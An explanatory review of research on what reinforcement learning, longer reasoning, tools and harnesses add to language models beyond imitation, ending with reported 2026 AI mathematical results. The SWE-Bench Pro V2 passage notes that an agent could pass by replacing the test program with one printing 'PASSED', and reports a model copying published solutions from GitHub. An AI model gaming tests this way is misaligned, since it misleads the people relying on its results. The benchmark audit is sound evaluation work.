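A numbered seed reproduces each copy's noise, so a developer would need only about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, to record which 50 of the 5,000 copies to keep. Such a large improvement from so little information suggests that pretraining had put the model very close to many better versions of itself. The same procedure barely improved an untrained network. But its gains levelled off as the number of copies grew, and Gan and Isola leave open whether it could ever produce dramatically new skills.

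### Knowing when to take a step

The experiments above compare scores, while Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activity in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

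They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the trained model helps to steer it. Where the two disagree about the next token, the trained model's internal state determines which type of step to encourage, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{trained}-\text{base}}$$

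Recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for four distilled ones, although the program steered only 5 to 12% of tokens for the first group. In tests on two of the models, choosing the type of step at random cut recovery from 77% to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

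The largest models give the fairest comparison, because among small models, the distilled ones scored far higher than those trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500 for models with 32 billion weights.

| Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

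The difference is still large, but 40% of the gap remains even with reinforcement learning. On a second set of competition problems, about half remains for both larger RL-trained models. The remaining gap could reflect new skill or just a weakness of the steering. Venhoff and colleagues similarly say that the distilled models' low recovery might come from poorly chosen vectors.

Learning when to act may also be a bigger change than it sounds. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector from a base model that, when added to the corresponding reasoning model, makes it go back and reconsider. Adding the same vector to the base model has no such effect. The base model already represented something relevant, but further training had to connect that representation to the behaviour.

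### Longer training and a little teaching

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, is the best-known result on the other side. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on a much wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given. They conclude that, with enough training on novel tasks, reinforcement learning can find solutions that are "entirely absent in base models".

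Their curves stop at 256 attempts, too few to show that a solution is entirely absent. The starting model had also already learned from R1's reasoning, so it was not a pure base model. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the earlier findings as a general law of RLVR. Training for longer on more varied problems may well do more than repeating the same 2,000.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning on five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. In the combined method, a stronger model first wrote solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the student could solve in 256 attempts. The student imitated these solutions and then practised by reinforcement learning.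 After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the starting models.

With a few dozen worked solutions to train on, a model can apparently learn to solve problems from which it would learn nothing through RLVR alone. This is evidence that training on worked solutions and reinforcement learning work well together, but not that reinforcement learning alone can expand what a model is able to do.

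All these models are small by current standards. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a newer base model, notes that base models with 35 and 120 billion weights can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, though only in some attempts. So larger models also have occasional successes that RLVR can build on. It is harder to measure how far RLVR takes larger models beyond what they could already do, because the leading developers don't release their base models and outsiders can't draw the same curves.

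### Combining known skills

Combinations of existing skills are a more promising place to look for new abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied a model that had to predict the results of made-up operations on strings of letters. One operation might reverse a word and another might repeat its first letter, and the model has to predict the result of applying both. They found that reinforcement learning could teach the model to combine operations it already knew, which they count as a new skill.

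*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides the cleanest evidence, because the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. They pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts helped only at first.

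*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies models playing Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It represents each solution as a tree showing which calculations feed into which. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and produce solutions with tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones. A pass@k score would show that the answers improved, but not that the model was reusing parts of solutions in new arrangements.

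The tasks used in reinforcement learning make a large difference. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models were trained only on chains of three operations, then tested on chains of other lengths, up to eight. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unseen combinations by about 40 percentage points on average compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. In another comparison, reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on unseen combinations by 10 points, while reinforcement learning on combined operations raised it by 38. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks.

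The effect also appears in somewhat larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A model with 30 billion weights trained on these pairs solved 78% of three-problem chains, compared with 58% for one trained on the original problems. Both models had gone through reinforcement learning, so the result shows the benefit of training on the right problems, but not how either model compares with a base model.

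Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights learned separate mathematical skills well, often scoring above 69%, but did not reliably combine them. Its accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where a problem required a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that knew all the separate operations but gained nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The same training helped substantially when the models' fine-tuning data had included some chains of two.

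This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues, as *Select and Improve* acknowledges. A likely explanation is that the models differed in how often they combined skills by chance before training. Training can make an occasional behavior reliable and extend it to longer chains of skills, but it can't reward a behavior that never appears.

### Twenty correct steps in a row

Byrnes doubts that *ProRL* proved its claim, and gives an example in which a base model could fail every time despite being capable of each step. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the problem with probability $0.1^{20}=10^{-20}$. If RLVR raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

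| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10^{-20}$ | practically 0% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | over 99.9% |

Gradual improvement on the individual steps can look like an ability appearing suddenly. When the model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 80%, pass@256 rises from almost zero to almost 100%. Training could not start with this problem, but it could start with two-step problems, which the base model solves 1% of the time, and move on to longer ones as the steps become reliable.

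The trained model has a new ability if ability is measured by pass@k. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, the base model would need to write about $10^{23}$ tokens to expect one success, which is over three billion times the amount of text in Microsoft's pretraining data. But the base model could already do every step, so the ability is old if each step is considered separately. Byrnes takes this second view and wouldn't call the improvement from 10% to 95% a new way of solving the problem.

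The answer also depends on what help the base model gets. If a program could check each step as soon as the model wrote it, the model could retry that step until it was right. That would take about 10 tries per step and 200 in total, instead of $10^{20}$ complete attempts. The same base model is therefore fairly capable at this problem with the checker and hopeless without it. RLVR has much the same effect as the checker, but it works in advance, by training the model to choose the right step itself.

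This makes it hard to test the origin claim by looking for problems that a base model never solves. The model in the example would easily pass that test, even though it learned every step by imitation.

### Bits of selection

Byrnes suggests another way to divide the credit, by counting how much each stage of training narrows down the possible answers. Doubling the probability of success takes one bit of selection, so a stage that raises it from $p_0$ to $p_1$ contributes

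$$\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

bits. In Byrnes's made-up example, imitation raises the chance of accomplishing a task from $10^{-100}$ for random text to 0.1%, and RLVR then raises it to 90%. Imitation contributes 322 bits and RLVR about 10, or 3% of the total.

RLVR contributes 65 bits in the example with 20 steps, but imitation also contributes more when a solution is long, because random text would do much worse on it. If a step takes ten tokens and a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, random text gets a particular step right with probability $10^{-50}$. Imitation then contributes 163 bits per step and RLVR just over 3. Both contributions grow in proportion to the number of steps, so RLVR's share is about 2% whether the solution has one step or 20.

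The number of bits is a poor measure of practical importance. Raising a model's chance of success from $10^{-100}$ to $10^{-50}$ takes 166 bits and makes no noticeable difference, while raising it from 0.1% to 90% takes 10 bits and turns a useless system into one that people might pay for. The total also depends on the starting point. Counting from random letters instead of random tokens would attribute more bits to imitation, even though the model would be the same.

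What the count does capture is how unlikely it would be to reach the solution without human text.

### Definitions and evidence

Whether a reliable chain of familiar steps counts as a new ability depends on how "ability" is defined, so more experiments won't settle it. Someone who knows how each chess piece moves knows every kind of move in a brilliant game, but few would say this person already has a grandmaster's ability. Success on the whole task is usually the better standard for predicting what a model can do at work, but the steps matter more for deciding whether its ideas came from people.

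To test whether RLVR also teaches steps that the base model would almost never take, researchers can give the base model a successful solution by the trained model and measure the probability it assigns to each token. Yue and colleagues did something close to this for two AIME problems. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average under a model, and found that the trained model's solutions were quite likely under the base model.

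An average can hide a crucial step, though. Suppose the base model gives each of a solution's 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.11. If one token instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, although the whole solution is now about 900,000 times less likely. A new idea in a proof could easily be a single surprising step among hundreds of routine ones. A better test would be to find the least likely steps and check whether the solution still works without them. So far, the evidence from small open models suggests that RLVR mostly makes known steps more reliable and, with suitable practice, leads models to combine them in ways the base model almost never does. This evidence doesn't rule out that leading models, after much longer training, also learn some steps that nobody taught them.

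## What longer reasoning, tools and harnesses add

A model's weights are fixed after training, but its results still depend on how people run it. They can let it write a longer chain of thought before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and pick one attempt. They can also put it in a harness that supplies tools, memory, task feedback, and other agents to share the work. These methods use more inference compute without adding to what the model learned from human text.

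### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes on empty files. The model and the harness would take turns, roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request | Harness |
| 2 | Reasons about the crash and asks to search the code for the function that opens files | Model |
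| 3 | Runs the search and adds the results to the conversation | Harness |
| 4 | Works out that the function never checks for an empty file, and writes a correction | Model |
| 5 | Saves the correction to the file | Harness |
| 6 | Asks to run the tests | Model |
| 7 | Runs them and returns the error message from one that still fails | Harness |
| 8 | Revises the correction, or declares the job finished | Model |
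| 9 | Shortens the conversation if it has grown too long, and stops the run at a set limit | Harness |

The model only reads and writes text. The harness does everything else, and most of that work is routine. The mini-SWE-agent harness, which gives the model only a command line, is 100 lines long, according to its developers.

The model doesn't remember earlier steps, so the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. If the instructions take $b$ tokens and each step adds $a$ more, then over $n$ steps the model reads

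$$nb + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 800 tokens of instructions and 1,000 new tokens per step, 100 steps come to about 5 million tokens. Ten agents that take ten steps each would read only about 530,000 between them, which is one reason to divide up a long job.

Some harnesses spend more compute on each step. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a simple loop called ReAct, in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It also describes a more elaborate harness called Triframe. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

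### How much of the gain is longer reasoning

RLVR made models better at reasoning and also taught them to reason for longer. To separate the two effects, Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet model that it was probably trained from. Let $g$ be the earlier model's accuracy with answers of $n_0$ tokens, and $f(n)$ the reasoning model's accuracy with $n$ tokens. The total gain is then

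$$f(n_1)-g \;=\; \underbrace{f(n_0)-g}_{\text{better at the same length}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(n_1)-f(n_0)}_{\text{longer reasoning}}$$

The table gives both parts in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Better at the same length | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
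| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier attributed about half the gain to longer reasoning. They measured the other half with the new model's reasoning mode turned off, but even then it wrote about twice as much as the old model, so that half included some of the benefit of length.

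The split between training and extra length depends on which is applied first, just as the split between knowledge and reliability depended on order. Ord applies the training first. If the earlier model had been made to write 30 times as much before that training, it might have rambled and gained very little, and training would then account for nearly all of the gain. The second column is better understood as the joint effect of extra tokens and the training that made them useful.

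The first column is still informative about imitation, because the reasoning model was only 4 to 9 points better at equal length. That is roughly what one would expect if RLVR mostly taught the model to keep applying methods it already had, by checking its work and trying another approach when one failed. However, the comparison covers only one pair of old models from one company.

### What each gain costs

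In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated how much compute the gains required. In two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase therefore added roughly 30 percentage points for inference and 15 for reinforcement learning. To match the gain from increasing inference compute by a factor of $I$, a developer would have to increase reinforcement learning compute by a factor of about $I^2$.

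| Gain in accuracy | Increase in inference compute | Increase in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 3× | 10× |
| 30 points | 10× | 100× |
| 60 points | 100× | 10,000× |

At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning without using much more compute overall, because they started with so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that such increases would soon be impractical and that most further gains from this kind of training would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the model.

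Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RLVR helps largely by making outputs longer, but argues that the added cost falls quickly. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability drops very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Benchmark results may overstate the trend, because small models trained on larger models' outputs tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

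The essay also calls the evidence on training thin. OpenAI's charts had few data points, and the company had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. A better training recipe can also make the curve much steeper. Reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute, and comparing slopes does not account for these tasks.

Progress has not slowed since Ord wrote, and at Anthropic it has sped up. Better recipes and data could explain this even if Ord was right about the returns to compute.

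### Studies of scaling reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of processor time measuring those returns directly. They trained models mostly on mathematics and tested them on held-out problems from the same collection. The share of attempts that succeeded followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

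Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 1,000 hours. The model then reaches 40% after 1,000 hours, 50% after 3,000 and 56% after 9,000, so each tripling of compute adds less than the one before.

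For their largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling varied by recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in a single layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one early version, so a model that stops improving has not necessarily used up everything it learned in pretraining. Allowing longer chains of thought slowed training at first but raised the ceiling. A much larger pretrained model beat the small one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning, which suggests that what a model learns by imitation strongly affects how much it gains later.

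*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports this. It studies models that first learn from human chess and then practise by reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining kept improving the models' chance of finding at least one good answer in many attempts.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both fit the data very well, because the curve flattens only after far more training than most researchers can afford. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. That range is much narrower than the factor of 10,000 in Ord's estimate, which is best treated as a rough summary of o1 and o3.

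Predictions can reach further in simpler settings. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks from scratch on two video games and predicted their skill at up to 100 times the compute. An agent trained with ten times as much compute as another would outscore it about four times in five. But they found irregularities within the overall trend and doubt that every task has a scaling law.

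### Many attempts and a checker

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@10 is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$$

Making ten attempts helps only if something can recognise the right one. Someone who picks one of the ten at random is still right 20% of the time. A majority vote does better only if the wrong answers mostly differ from one another.

Most checkers are somewhere between perfect and useless. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right and $q$ the chance that the checker wrongly accepts a bad one. Suppose that it always accepts a good one and that a program submits the first attempt it accepts, out of at most $k$. The chance of submitting a right answer is

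$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}\,\Big(1-\big[(1-p)(1-q)\big]^k\Big)$$

| Bad attempts that the checker accepts | 20% success rate, 10 attempts | 1% success rate, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 87% |
| 1% | 87% | 49% |
| 10% | 69% | 9% |
| All | 20% | 1% |

A checker that accepts one bad attempt in a hundred is almost as good as a perfect one on the easier problem. On the harder problem, about half the attempts it accepts are bad, because bad attempts are far more common than good ones. Making more attempts doesn't fix this. The rarer success is, the more reliable the checker has to be, and few fields have anything as reliable as a program that verifies formal proofs.

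Software tests fall well short of that standard. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, audited a benchmark of 731 programming tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them. In 34 tasks, the tests were too weak. One set accepted a storage function that always reported finding nothing. In another 141, the tests checked for something the instructions never mentioned, so they could reject good work. The old grading system also ran on the same virtual machine as the agent, so an agent could pass without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

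### Changing the harness or changing the model

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses to measure the harness's effect, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. The repeats matter because the same model in the same harness gets different results each time. The table shows how many tasks three of the models solved in each run, out of the 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

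| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Changing the model makes a much larger difference than changing the harness. At the median, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed 26%. No harness was best for every model. The differences between harnesses were also small in spreadsheet editing and data analysis, though those tests covered only one model.

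For some combinations, the harness did affect scores. On a larger set of 445 tasks, one Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. A likely reason is that OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. This happened in 34 runs, 33 of which failed.

Dan and colleagues also found that the harness had a small effect when they ran three models in three harnesses on their repaired benchmark. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and between repeated runs.

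METR compared harnesses by time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, did not clearly beat METR's own harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with plain ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of METR's results, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Both products are designed for users who check in on the work, which nobody did in METR's tests, so they may help more in ordinary use.

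Other studies report much larger effects. Liu and Han cite two in which the best and worst harnesses were 24 and 27 points apart. In the second, one harness scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a full one, so part of the 27-point gap may come from how well the researchers connected each harness. Most such studies run each combination only once, and scores from ten identical runs can differ by as much as 6 points.

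Harnesses differ more in token use than in success rates. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that tokens per solved task varied up to 40-fold between harnesses, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

All these experiments compare one working harness with another, so they don't measure the value of having a harness at all. That value is very large for this kind of work, because a model that can't open files or run tests would have to correct a program it has never seen. Most of the value seems to come from basic access to the files and a command line, since mini-SWE-agent provides little else and performs about as well as full commercial products.

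### Whether the advantage fades

Elaborate harnesses seem to have helped older models more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% with Anthropic's own harness. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites practitioners' reports of a gap of 4 to 10 points between standard and custom harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5. Liu and Han found a gap of about 2 points for Opus 5.5. These comparisons used different settings, and Opus 5.5 already solved over 93% of most of the tasks, which left little room for a gap. But on the 45 hardest tasks, where a larger gap was possible, the harnesses' results still differed by no more than two tasks.

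Claude Opus 5 solved almost as many hard tasks in a year-old version of Claude Code as in the current one, and removing the file-editing tools or the command line also lowered the number only slightly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which a planning step made weaker models more accurate but mainly reduced the cost of running stronger ones.

Memory is an exception. A stronger model may no longer need advice on how to work, but it still can't use information that the harness has discarded. The same paper cites an experiment by Lewis in which a model could keep only a short conversation. Better management of what it kept raised the number of tasks it solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. GPT-6 Astra also did far better in the ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

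### Teams of agents

Limited memory is also the main argument for using several agents. Current models can read about a million tokens at once, and a harness has to summarize anything beyond that. Ord suggests that a team may become competitive with a single agent beyond that limit, though the agents would also have to send each other summaries, which similarly lose detail.

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes Cursor's harness for large programming projects, in which planners only split a goal into parts and workers only write the code for one part each. Cursor asked an old and a new version of this harness to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and didn't know about the tests Cursor would use to grade them.

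After four hours, the new version passed 73 to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11 to 77%. With Grok 4.5, agents in the old version kept editing the same files and produced over 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused the run in its second hour, while the new version produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. One fix was a separate agent whose only job was to settle such conflicts.

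In Cursor's experiment, the harness mattered more than the choice among several strong models, the opposite of the result for single programming tasks. Only a large project has a coordination problem, and giving each worker a better model doesn't automatically solve it. The evidence is Cursor's account of its own product, with one graded run per configuration. Both versions of the harness used teams of agents, so the experiment doesn't show that a team beats a single agent. SQLite's code is public and was probably in the models' training data, so the agents may have remembered parts of its design.

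The choice of models mainly affected the cost, which ranged from \$1,339 to \$10,565. The cheapest combination used a leading model to plan and a less expensive one to write the code.

### Using human knowledge and adding to it

When a harness lets a model reason longer or try again, the model mostly uses abilities it already gained in training. The resulting improvements are compatible with the origin claim. They also mean that progress between two dates can come from using more compute for each answer, without any new data.

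Tools are different because they bring in new information. An agent that corrects its work after an error message is learning from an experiment, even though it forgets the result when the conversation ends. Tools also let an agent find and copy human work. Before Dan and colleagues closed off the internet, one leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks. Once GitHub, which hosted the solutions, was blocked, the model could solve only 237 of those tasks. This copying is literal imitation, but a count of training documents would not include it because it happened after training.

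A harness can also produce the next model's training data. If a model solves a type of problem 2% of the time and makes a hundred attempts at each one, a reliable checker will find at least one correct solution for about 87% of such problems. A developer can train a new model on those solutions, and the new model may then succeed on the first attempt. Cursor has used its teams of agents to write billions of tokens of training data.

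Elaborate harnesses may now add so little partly because models are trained on work done in harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, so training had evidently built some of the first harness's way of working into their weights. Experiments that run a finished model in different harnesses can't detect this contribution, because the model keeps what it learned from earlier harnesses in every one.

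## What the mathematical results of 2026 say about imitation

Nobody has published an answer to an open problem in mathematics, so a model that solves one can't be repeating the solution from its training text or finding it online, as one leading model did on 351 programming tasks. But the model can still copy a great deal from the literature on a famous problem, which includes definitions, partial results, methods that solved easier versions, reasons why other methods fail, and experts' guesses about the answer. Open problems are therefore a hard test for the narrow form of the coverage claim, that models succeed only where the data contains a solution or a close relative of one. They are a much easier test for the origin claim, because a model could solve an open problem using only ideas it learned from people.

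### The results

Before the results of 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal at the Olympiad was a good baseline for what leading models could do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more conjectures disproved in July, one of them 153 years old. The largest results came in the autumn.

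| Date | Result | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down under a smooth outside force | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| 6 October | Results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems | An internal OpenAI model |
| 26 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | An OpenAI model, with a separate refutation by a Claude model |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes can break down with no outside force | Two mathematicians with heavy use of AI |
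| 20 November | The generalized Riemann hypothesis is true | One mathematician with internal Claude models |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* reports that the proof took 88 hours. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

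The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst cases, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. Pearl's *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (2026) covers OpenAI's refutation and two other results, one of which settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. If the exponent were $n/\log_2 n$, for example, the method would take about $2^{100}$ steps for 1,000 variables instead of $2^{1000}$.

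VP ≠ VNP compares two quantities that mathematicians calculate from a square table of numbers. If the rows of a small table are $a, b$ and $c, d$, these are

$$\text{determinant} = ad-bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad+bc$$

For a table with 20 rows, both formulas have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ terms. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand operations, but the new theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent as tables grow. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

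The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, lie on a single line. The generalized version covers a family of related functions. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean, which have passed several independent checks. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages.

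### Success rates, costs and counterexamples

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the October release four days after it appeared. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, and settled special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By the time of their analysis, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

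They estimate that an average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, costing very roughly \$100 to \$1,000. More than nine in ten attempts failed, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost OpenAI about \$1,000 to \$11,000 in total. This is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

The success rate depends heavily on who picks the problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), on his blog Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get the ten results it published in August, which would be a rate of 2%. He wasn't sure how reliable the source was. Responding to the October release in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had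 not explained how it selected problems or how often the model failed. Those details would also help test the coverage claim, since a list of failures could show whether the model did worse in fields with little literature.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at all the results of the previous six months, including those by people who relied heavily on AI. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, 32 had been resolved in that time, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. This ranking is better for the purpose than a developer's own list, because a company can't improve its score by leaving out the problems its model failed to solve.

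Both analyses also counted counterexamples. Disproving a general statement takes a single case where it fails, which a patient search might find, while proving one takes an argument that covers every case. Counterexamples made up 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. So the models do not depend especially on finding counterexamples.

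### What the proofs used from earlier work

The Navier–Stokes result shows how much help the literature can give. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed a way of building a singularity in stages. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, explained their strategy within a day of OpenAI's announcement. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, writes the equation of motion as

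$$N(u)=f$$

where $u$ is the flow and $f$ is the outside force. The construction starts with a gentle flow $u_{\text{lo}}$ and adds a small region of much finer ripples, $u_{\text{hi}}$. The force then has to change by

$$f_{\text{hi}} = N(u_{\text{lo}}+u_{\text{hi}})-N(u_{\text{lo}})$$

The key step is to find ripples that are fairly strong but barely change the force. The combined flow then becomes the new $u_{\text{lo}}$, and the next stage adds still finer ripples. In the limit, the flow becomes singular while the force stays well behaved. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) adds that the gentle part of the flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, while the ripples hardly affect the gentle part.

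The hard part is keeping the force smooth, which means that every one of its derivatives must stay finite. If stage $k$ adds a force of size $\varepsilon_k$ that oscillates with frequency $\lambda_k$, its $m$-th derivative has a size of about $\varepsilon_k\lambda_k^m$, so the construction needs

$$\sum_k \varepsilon_k\,\lambda_k^{m} < \infty \quad\text{for every } m$$

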